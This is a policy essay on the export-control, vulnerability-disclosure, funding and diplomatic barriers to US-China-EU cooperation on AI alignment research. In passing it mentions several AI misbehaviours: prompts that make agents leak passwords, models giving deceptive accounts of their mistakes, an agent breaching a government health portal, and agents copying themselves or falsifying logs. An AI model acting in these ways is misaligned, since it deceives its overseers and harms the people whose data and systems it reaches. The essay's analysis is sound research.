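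China's 2021 regulations on software vulnerabilities are the biggest obstacle to sharing red-team findings. They require a company to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. People who discover flaws generally may not publish them before the company has a fix. They also may not share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.

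A Chinese tester who found a flaw in an American company's agent could report it to that company, but not to a clearing house in Singapore. If the method also worked on a Chinese model, she could tell that model's developer, but the developer would have to inform the ministry within two days. A clearing house that notified three developers on the same day, one of them Chinese, would in practice also be notifying the Chinese government.

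In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found an extremely serious flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry then suspended the division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

How far the regulations cover AI is less certain. They apply to "network products", including software. A prompt that makes an agent reveal passwords looks like a flaw in such a product, but a model's tendency to give deceptive accounts of its own mistakes fits the definition less clearly. A Chinese tester who relies on a narrow reading of the rule to share findings with foreigners takes a personal risk for their benefit.

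Researchers may also be unable to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because officials feared that the travelers would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Chinese scientists still attend foreign meetings. But the people who know most about the newest models are likely to face the strictest limits, so a joint laboratory abroad might recruit excellent professors but no one from the teams that train those models.

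### European controls and guidance

The EU's dual-use regulation requires licences for exports of listed goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The list includes some advanced chips but not AI models as such. National authorities can also demand a licence for unlisted items if they suspect certain military uses. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. It defines basic research more narrowly than the American rules do, excluding work with a mainly practical aim, such as much alignment research. The exclusion matters little unless the EU adds alignment methods to the list.

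To protect research security, EU governments recommended in May 2024 that universities and funders check the background of foreign partners and assess the risks before starting a project. The recommendation is not binding, but the European Commission considers AI one of the four most sensitive technologies. Some French laboratories face stricter rules because they are in restricted zones, where foreign visitors need a ministry's approval before starting work.

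Funding is the firmest limit on joint research. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, normally requires Chinese partners to pay their own costs. It excludes them from "innovation actions", which develop technologies close to the market, and its 2026–2027 work programme extends the exclusion to more research on sensitive technologies. A Paris laboratory can still work with a Chinese one, but it may have to find French or private funding.

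The EU AI Act obliges the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential material that developers hand over. The Commission may share this material with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees enough confidentiality. It could plausibly agree on such an arrangement with Britain or Japan. OpenAI would object strongly to one with Beijing, and a Chinese developer would probably object just as strongly to one with Washington.

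### What companies refuse

Even if all three governments gave permission, a company could refuse to share its models. Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer's lawyers would insist on a confidentiality contract. They would also want to read any paper before publication. American export rules allow a brief check for trade secrets, but if the contract gave the company a general right to block the paper, the university would lose its fundamental research exemption. It could then be illegal for the university to include its Chinese partner.

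The leading American companies also refuse Chinese customers. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its service in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic banned companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based, arguing that Chinese law can force them to share data with the intelligence services. A company can exempt a safety study from its own terms, but it would have to explain the exemption to the officials and legislators it has been warning about China.

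Copying is the main reason for this suspicion. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the US government accused six companies of copying. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common. That is partly a fair defense, because developers routinely distill their own larger models into smaller ones, and copying a competitor through a paid service may break a contract without being a crime. But the reply does not address the alleged fake accounts.

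A safety study can look like an attempt to copy a model because the two can involve similar numbers of exchanges. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. A safety study that ran 1,000 scenarios ten times under each of ten conditions would collect 100,000.

Competition law is a smaller barrier to joint research than to the slowdown that Amodei wants. Competitors can generally share a description of a jailbreak or develop a safety test together, but they may not agree on prices or jointly hold back products. A 1993 American law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research before condemning it, and reduces the damages a project can face if the partners notify the government beforehand. The legal risk begins when the partners discuss release dates or agree that nobody will sell a model until all of them have fixed a flaw.

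### The rules by depth of joint work

The table shows how each barrier affects the four depths of cooperation. "Free" means that the rule creates no obstacle, though another in the table might.

| Barrier | Exchanging documents | Parallel testing | Joint testing | Sharing models, computers or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US technology controls | Free if published or meant for publication | Free with open-weight models | Free with open-weight models, unsettled for access to closed ones | May need a licence for closed weights or chip technology |
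| Entity List | Free if published, otherwise a licence | Free with public models and code | Free with public models and code | Licence, usually refused |
| US chip controls | Free | Free if each side uses its own computers | Licence if the test needs new chips in China or Singapore | Licence for such chips, and for large-scale remote access |
| Science and Technology Agreement | Covers basic research only | Gives little cover for AI | Gives little cover for AI | Gives little cover for AI |
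| Chinese vulnerability rules | Forbid sending undisclosed flaws abroad, except to the product's maker | Scores free, undisclosed flaws forbidden | Forbid showing undisclosed flaws to foreign partners | Forbid showing undisclosed flaws to foreign partners |
| Chinese data, secrecy and technology rules | Free for ordinary research data, secrets forbidden | Free for ordinary scores | Review for important or large amounts of personal data | Licence for listed technology, and possible travel limits |
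| EU dual-use rules | Free if public | Free with public models | Free unless the test uses listed technology | Licence for listed chips and technology |
| Horizon Europe limits | Free | Free without EU money | Exclude Chinese partners from some projects | Exclude Chinese partners from some projects |
| EU AI Office confidentiality | Forbids sharing company secrets without an arrangement | Free for public results | Forbids using company secrets without an arrangement | Forbids sharing company secrets without an arrangement |
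| Company terms and trade secrets | Company decides | Free with open-weight models, within their licences | Company decides for closed models | Company decides |
| Competition law | Free for safety findings, risky for release plans | Free | Free | Free for research, risky for agreements to delay products |

Parallel testing of open-weight models faces the fewest legal and commercial barriers, because the parties need to exchange only their test and their scores. Exchanging documents may reveal an undisclosed flaw or a company secret, even though it seems a shallower form of cooperation.

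### One experiment in three places

Three researchers, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a university in Paris and a university in California, want to find out whether an open-weight model's internal calculations show signs of deception. They plan to give the model a sales job and an incentive to lie to a customer, then record which parts of the network become active when it lies.

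The American and his Beijing colleague choose Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each can download the weights, run the experiment on local computers and discuss it by video. The American needs no licence, because the weights are public and the team intends to publish its work. He would be safest posting his code openly before his colleague downloads it, to avoid any dispute over whether unfinished code qualifies for the exemption. He may still need to persuade his university's export office, especially if it reads the exemption as strictly as the University of South Florida's does.

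The Beijing researcher can probably send back scores and measurements under the exemption for academic cooperation, though her institute may want to check them for secrets first. The Paris researcher should assess the risks of working with a Chinese institute, and she may not be able to use Horizon Europe money. All three can put their names on the paper.

Difficulties start if the researchers need equipment. The American researcher would need a licence to send an H100 to Beijing and would almost certainly not get one. He could instead offer his colleague an account on his university's computer. The computing involved would be far below the November limit, but the university's lawyers would probably hesitate to open an account for a listed institute. It is simpler for each team to use its own machines, even if the Beijing team has to wait longer for results.

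Suppose the experiment reveals a prompt that makes Kimi K3 send a customer's password to a stranger. If the Beijing researcher finds it first, she may tell Moonshot, but the vulnerability rules appear to forbid her from telling her co-authors. If the American finds it first, he can tell Moonshot, and he can probably tell her too because he intends to publish it later. Moonshot must inform the Chinese ministry in either case. The team should decide before it starts who will report a flaw and how long everyone will wait before publishing it.

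Choosing a closed model such as Claude would change much more. The Californian and the Parisian can question it as ordinary customers, within the company's terms. Their Beijing colleague cannot open an account, and sending her thousands of Claude's answers could look like help with distillation. The team could not see the model's internal calculations, so it would have to study deception from the answers alone.

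To repeat the original experiment, the researchers would need the weights. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, even if letting them converse with the model is not. Anthropic would therefore need a licence to give the weights to the Beijing institute. It might not need one for the Paris laboratory, now that the special control on weights has gone, but the government could demand one by letter. The fundamental research exemption would not help, because it does not cover controlled technology that goes into a project. Realistically, the American and European researchers could study Claude together only if Anthropic agreed, and their Chinese colleague would have to rely on the published paper.

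### Barriers that need no new law

Governments could remove most of these barriers without legislation. In Washington, BIS could license a particular project, exempt alignment research or revise the November chip rule. A committee from several departments would have to vote unanimously to take the Beijing institute off the Entity List, but the president could press its members to agree. The State Department could also negotiate wider coverage in the Science and Technology Agreement.

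Chinese ministries could change the vulnerability regulations themselves, for example by letting approved researchers send AI findings to a named clearing house abroad. The laws on state secrets and data security come from the national legislature, but officials decide in practice what counts as a state secret or important data. Travel advice is even easier to withdraw because it isn't published law.

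The European Commission could negotiate a confidentiality arrangement with a foreign regulator and, with the member states' support, reopen parts of Horizon Europe to Chinese partners. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act to relax the AI Office's basic duty of confidentiality.

Fewer of the American barriers require legislation. Only Congress can end the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA. Congress or the courts would also have to settle whether access to a closed model is an export, because BIS can change its interpretation again. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute AI companies that coordinate on safety, but private customers could still sue them under competition law, so full protection would require a statute.

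A joint programme that relied on one official's licence could lose it suddenly. The Commerce Department cut off Fable and Mythos in an afternoon. The programme's founders could ask for licences that last as long as the project and require several months' notice before cancellation. They could also keep the core of the programme on open-weight models and published code, which researchers need hardly any permission to use.

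## What governments have agreed since 2023, and why it stops short of research

The American and Chinese governments could lift most of the legal barriers to joint alignment research without new laws, but they have shown little sign of wanting to. Between 2023 and 2026 they took six main steps together on AI. Some produced statements of principle and others set up channels for talks, but none led to joint research or testing by officials or scientists from both governments.

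### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, at a summit in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In this statement, they warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The United States and China have not come as close to promising joint research since. The International AI Safety Report grew out of that summit, but the network of safety institutes that governments set up a year later left out China.

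American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research, and that US technology controls were not up for negotiation. At the meeting, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting, and they did not hold one while Joe Biden was president.

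Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. This further statement was welcome, but it did not require either country to show the other anything.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement first, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May. The two governments promised only to hold talks and published no agenda.

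Expectations were low when Xi came to Washington in September. That morning Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the visit to call for AI safeguards, so he evidently wanted more.

The summit nevertheless produced the firmest result so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a line for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each government would tell the other. Both governments confirmed the incident line and promised to speed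 up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reports. That subject belongs to alignment research, so the exchange would be a step closer to joint research, but the two sides would still only be sharing documents. Bessent described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish, which suggests it was not yet working six weeks after the summit.

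Nine days later Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. This does not strictly contradict Bessent, because two governments can compare tests without regulating anyone. But it leaves American negotiators little to offer if the Chinese ask for common rules in return for information.

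### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, but it is not entirely clear whether the exchange due by November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session with named officials or published anything about how the other tests its models, though their experts may have met privately.

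Some news reports went further. Official texts don't support the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) lists only one agreement, to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". On AI, it reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation, but describes no specific safety mechanism. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared a few days later.

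Trump then made a similar claim, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. This is a real change from September, when Trump wanted to leave the subject alone, but it is only a spoken promise by one of the two leaders. The word "minimum" seems to have no official source.

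Bessent told CNBC the same day that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than the nuclear decisions discussed in Lima, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The two governments would still have to decide which actions count as major and how much a human has to do. For example, a general who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is nominally involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

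As of early December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to АиФ's Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two leaders also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. The other members may not get much done on AI either. Unnamed sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda. Even a short written text on the guardrails would be more than either government has published so far.

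### An incident with nobody to report it

Even if both leaders want the incident channel to work, their governments may have little to send through it. Lee and Hedlin argued in October that neither government has the institutions needed to support it.

An American company's AI agent could quite plausibly break into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, since Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Even if the company noticed the next day, no federal law would specifically require it to tell Washington, and bills that would create such a duty have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadline for reporting them and does not require companies to tell a regulator.

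If the company tells the government, it is unclear who should handle the report. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, is the natural choice. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, which is more than the Associated Press's figure of $10 million but a sixth of the nearly $90 million Britain's institute has. They also cite a Stanford count of 59 notable American models last year and one British model. If CAISSI spent its whole budget on testing those 59 models, it would have about $250,000 for each. The new Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for the government to receive reports of AI incidents, but the Force is not a regulator and cannot make companies use that system.

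US officials would then have to decide whether to inform Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, Washington might not report an agent that copied patients' records but left the hospital running.

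Finally, the message has to reach the right person in China. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government has, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, recently began requiring safety tests and protection against loss of control. But the industry ministry, the science ministry and the main economic planning agency also supervise AI, and some government bodies lack technical staff. China has no single specialised office with a clear mandate like CAISI in the US, so the American official might reach a diplomat who has to ask four agencies what the message means.

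Lee and Hedlin want the US government to require testing of frontier models and to set rules for outside auditors, whom an industry body or government agency would choose and pay. They suggest that China's internet regulator define what companies must report, while Chinese technical institutes develop and check the tests. Triolo adds that each side would need technical staff dedicated to the channel.

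These offices would also matter for research, because a joint test needs an official who can approve it, an engineer who understands it and a company that has to answer questions about the result. At present neither government has all three in one place. But American officials already review some models before release, and Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Both governments are therefore trying to work out what a dangerous model looks like, and they could compare their answers.

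### The race for leadership

Institutions for joint research are weak partly by political choice, because governments that wanted such research could pay for stronger ones. The Trump administration regards AI mainly as a contest. The German Marshall Fund quotes a social media post by the president that reads "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Bessent said in May that the United States could afford to discuss AI with China because it was ahead. After Shenzhen, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

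As long as American officials think they can talk safely only because they are ahead, they will be reluctant to share anything that might narrow the gap. An incident notice fits this outlook, since telling Beijing that an agent has escaped does not help a Chinese company catch up. Joint research might help one catch up, or a critic could at least say so. Chris McGuire has pointed out that China has its own reason to hold back, because it is close enough to hope to win.

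### Bargaining over trade and chips

The Treasury secretary leads the AI talks for the United States and also negotiates tariffs, and the two subjects come up at the same summits. This has helped in one respect, because trade gave Trump and Xi good reasons to meet three times in 2026, and they discussed AI each time. It seems unlikely that they would have met that often for AI safety alone.

But trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks. The new American chip rule, for example, came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Either government could show its displeasure by postponing a meeting about AI safety, which would hurt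 China much less than giving up exports.

Leaders also have reason to prefer easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust. Trump has less room to make concessions since Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Their win might make a legal duty to report AI incidents more likely, because some Democrats want much stricter regulation, but Trump could veto it. The new Congress may also be less willing than he is to accept cooperation with China.

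### The United Nations and the meaning of safety

Beijing wants the UN to lead on AI governance, while Trump rejects global rules. This disagreement did not prevent the incident channel, which needs no UN involvement, and it would not prevent two national institutes from running a test together. It is a bigger problem for a programme that includes the EU and other countries, because Washington would not accept a UN research body, and neither the network of safety institutes nor China's new organisation in Shanghai includes both rivals.

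The United States and China have compromised before. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution promoted safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one promoted help for developing countries. Neither was binding, which made them easier to support.

China and the United States also mean different things by "safety". In Xinhua's English report, Xi warns of "safety risks", while EconoTimes, citing the Chinese foreign ministry for the same remarks, writes of "security risks". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Chinese regulators apply it both to models that escape human control and to chatbots that give politically unwelcome answers. American officials have largely dropped the word "safety" and concentrate on national security. The American testing centre sees checking a Chinese model for backdoors as a security test,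 but the model's developer could easily see it as an accusation.

A joint programme could avoid some problems of definition by naming particular behaviour that both governments have reason to dislike, such as an agent copying itself to another computer or falsifying its logs. Definitions are harder to avoid in a political agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations found after the May summit that the two sides meant different things by "strategic stability", the phrase that now describes their whole relationship.

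### The European Union's part

The EU has discussed AI with China in its own digital dialogue. But it had no role in the channels that the US and China set up in 2026, and it has not visibly acted as a go-between.

The United States and China both attended the AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, and US Vice President JD Vance used his speech to attack heavy regulation.

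A mediator needs the trust of both sides, and the EU has strained relations with both. American officials treat its AI Act as a burden on US companies. Disputes over Russia's war in Ukraine, Chinese electric cars and rare earth supplies have damaged its relations with China. Europe also builds few frontier models, so it can offer little access to its own. Trump and Xi do not seem to want a mediator, since they meet often and deal with each other directly. Countries with less at stake have been better hosts, such as Switzerland for the Geneva talks and Singapore for the scientists.

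The EU has reporting rules that the incident channel lacks. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and this applies to American and Chinese models sold in Europe. A voluntary code accompanying the law gives developers two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Brussels could therefore learn about an American accident before Washington does. Confidentiality rules would prevent it from simply passing the details to China, but it could offer its definitions and deadlines as a model. I think this would be more useful than another summit, although American officials might reject them merely because they came from the AI Act.

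### First steps or the limit?

Optimists see the incident channel and the proposed testing exchange as first steps toward wider cooperation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA before the Shenzhen meeting that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counts institution-building among the May summit's less noticed achievements. Events since 2024 partly support the optimists. The two governments held one meeting that year and then let the talks lapse, but in 2026 they agreed on a dialogue in May and added an incident channel in September. Within eight weeks, Trump also went from wanting no guardrails to promising some.

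The record also supports McGuire's suspicion that the relationship can sustain little more cooperation. Geneva also looked like a first step at the time, but three years after Bletchley the governments have published no joint test, no common definition of an incident and no shared list of research problems. Scientists from both countries did write such a list in Singapore.

A working incident channel would not by itself lead to research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, but their scientists did not jointly measure each other's nuclear tests until 1988. A government can learn through a hotline that something has gone wrong, but to find out why, researchers would need logs, models and someone willing to answer awkward questions.

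An incident could still lead the two sides to exchange safety research, even if they called it crisis management. If an American agent damaged a Chinese system, Chinese officials would want to know what caused the failure and whether Chinese models could fail in the same way. A good answer might include safety research, such as a test that Chinese engineers could run on their own models. However, the American company might refuse to answer, and Chinese officials might suspect that the explanation was false.

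I think McGuire's reading is more likely to hold for the next year or two, mainly because neither government has yet given its own experts the money or authority joint work would need. But the channels are only a few months old, and several events would help show who is right.

| Event | Evidence of a first step | Evidence of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| A serious AI incident crosses the border | The affected government hears through the channel within days and learns the technical cause | It hears from the press, or gets a bare notice with no answers to its questions |
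| The exchange on testing models takes place | Each side gives the other actual tests, and both run them on the same open-weight model | They exchange general principles |
| Negotiators work on "joint guardrails" | Both governments publish the same text | No text appears, or the two accounts differ |
| Washington or Beijing imposes new trade or chip restrictions | The AI dialogue meets on schedule | One side postpones it |
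| Each government organises its own reporting | The United States makes reporting compulsory and China names one responsible office | Companies still decide what to report, and Chinese agencies still share the job |

The test of an open-weight model would be the most informative of these, and the governments could arrange it in a few months without licensing a chip or asking a company for access. If they haven't tried it by the end of 2027, despite regular summits, lack of time will be a weak explanation.
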